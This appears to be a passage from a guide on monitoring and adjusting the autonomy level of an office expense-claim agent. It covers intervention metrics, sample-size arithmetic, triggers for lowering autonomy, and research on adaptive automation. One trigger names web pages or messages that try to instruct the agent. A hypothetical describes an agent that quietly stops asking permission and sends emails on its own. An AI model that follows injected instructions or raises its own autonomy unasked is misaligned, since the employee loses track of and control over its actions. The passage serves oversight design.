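Whether or not an agent has a certificate, its owner needs to know how it performs in daily use. Five measures cover most of what matters:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Times the employee stops, corrects or takes over from the agent | A low count can mean good work or an inattentive employee |
| Regretted approvals | Actions the employee approved and later wished they hadn't | The employee has to notice and report them |
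| Undone work | Entries the employee later deletes or changes | Sometimes the employee has simply changed their mind |
| Missed errors | Mistakes that come to light after submission | Nobody finds them without a later check |
| User time per task | Minutes spent on instructions, answers, checks and repairs | It leaves out disruption to other work |

Lassiter and Bent list two ways to calculate an intervention rate. The first is the share of tasks that needed at least one intervention, so five of 20 claims gives 25%. The second is the number of interventions per 1,000 steps, so 12 interventions in 8,000 steps gives 1.5. The second rate can fall just because the agent takes more steps, so it is a poor basis for comparing versions. Like the field data on interruptions, these rates don't show how many errors people catch.

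Severe errors need a separate record. One risk score that Lassiter and Bent describe multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, with a mild violation counting as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. Four mild violations in 100 tasks therefore score the same as one severe violation, although an employer would probably respond to them very differently.

The log should also keep the agent's draft from before the employee corrects it. Samani and Atkeson cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 block-stacking problems, and for 88 after a checker sent back the faulty ones. The second figure measures the model and checker together. Similarly, a correct final claim doesn't show that the agent's draft was correct.

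The level is probably too high if missed errors or regretted approvals increase, or if the agent's actions often surprise the employee. It is probably too low if the employee's answers rarely change the result and helping the agent takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand. Before raising the level, the employer should have someone else check a few claims, because the log would also show few corrections if the employee were approving everything without reading it.

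### Raising and lowering the level

A cautious procedure for changing the level runs as follows:

1. Choose one kind of step, such as entering hotel bills, and record the model, tools and website involved.
2. Write down the conditions for raising and lowering the level before looking at the results.
3. Check every result until there are enough correct ones.
4. Raise that step by one level, between claims and with the employee's agreement.
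5. Keep checking a random sample.
6. Lower the level at once after any event on the list below, and start again from step 3.

The number of correct results needed depends on the error rate *e* that the employer can accept. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *e*, someone must check about 3/*e* results and find no errors. For a limit of 2%, the exact number is 149. If an employee files one claim a month with 40 entries, the agent would complete 149 entries in four months. It would submit only one claim a month, so gathering the same evidence about submission would take more than 12 years. A clean record therefore can't justify letting the agent submit claims alone. The calculation also assumes that the checks would catch any error and that errors are independent, so 149 correct results on similar hotel bills are little evidence that the agent handles taxi receipts correctly.

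Samani and Atkeson point out that an owner who stops checking won't notice if the work gets worse, so the random sample is needed. But small samples are slow to reveal a change. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, checking four of the 40 entries has a 19% chance of including an error, while checking all 40 has an 87% chance. The employee should therefore check every entry in the first claim after an update.

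These events should lower the level immediately:

- a new model or a major software update
- a new tool, account or folder
- a redesigned portal or a changed travel policy
- a new user who doesn't know the work
- a severe error, even if somebody caught it in time
- a sign that a web page or message has tried to give the agent instructions

*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for coding agents. An agent earns a level for one class of task by meeting set evidence standards, and loses it automatically if its results worsen, for instance after a model upgrade. It makes sense to lower a level faster than to raise it, because wrongly lowering it and wrongly raising it do different kinds of harm. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, the main harm at low levels is wasted time and bad advice, while at high levels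 it is unsafe changes that people reverse too late. The paper presents this as a design rule, not a measurement.

### Changing the level during the work

Engineers have long experimented with adaptive automation, which changes its level while a person is working. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* traces the idea to studies in which people's performance fell rapidly when they only watched for failures. Adaptive systems occasionally gave them small manual tasks. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, describes how a system can return control to a person when they are inattentive or take over work when they are overloaded.

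*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* reports studies in which people performed better when automation adapted to measurements of their mental state. However, *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* warns that a sound measurement doesn't necessarily identify a person's mental state or justify an intervention by the automation. An office agent has even weaker evidence of its operator's mental state, such as pauses in typing.

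The best-known problem is that the operator loses track of the current mode, and therefore of who is in control. Suppose an expense agent has always asked before writing to hotels, but stops asking when the employee seems busy. The employee may take its silence to mean that there is nothing to send, when the agent has already sent three messages. Coco's learning from feedback carries less of this risk because it affects only when the assistant offers help, and the user can ignore an offer.

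Letting people change the level themselves avoids some of this confusion. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let pilots switch between four modes, from manual control to high-level commands. The results were promising, but the pilots wanted to use several modes within one task. The expense claim also needs more than one level, since the employee lets the agent match receipts but submits the claim personally.

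An expense agent should therefore never raise its own level partway through a claim. If it has to lower its level, it should pause, tell the employee which steps now need them, and wait for confirmation. Otherwise, an employee who hasn't been following the work would be left in charge of a half-filled form.
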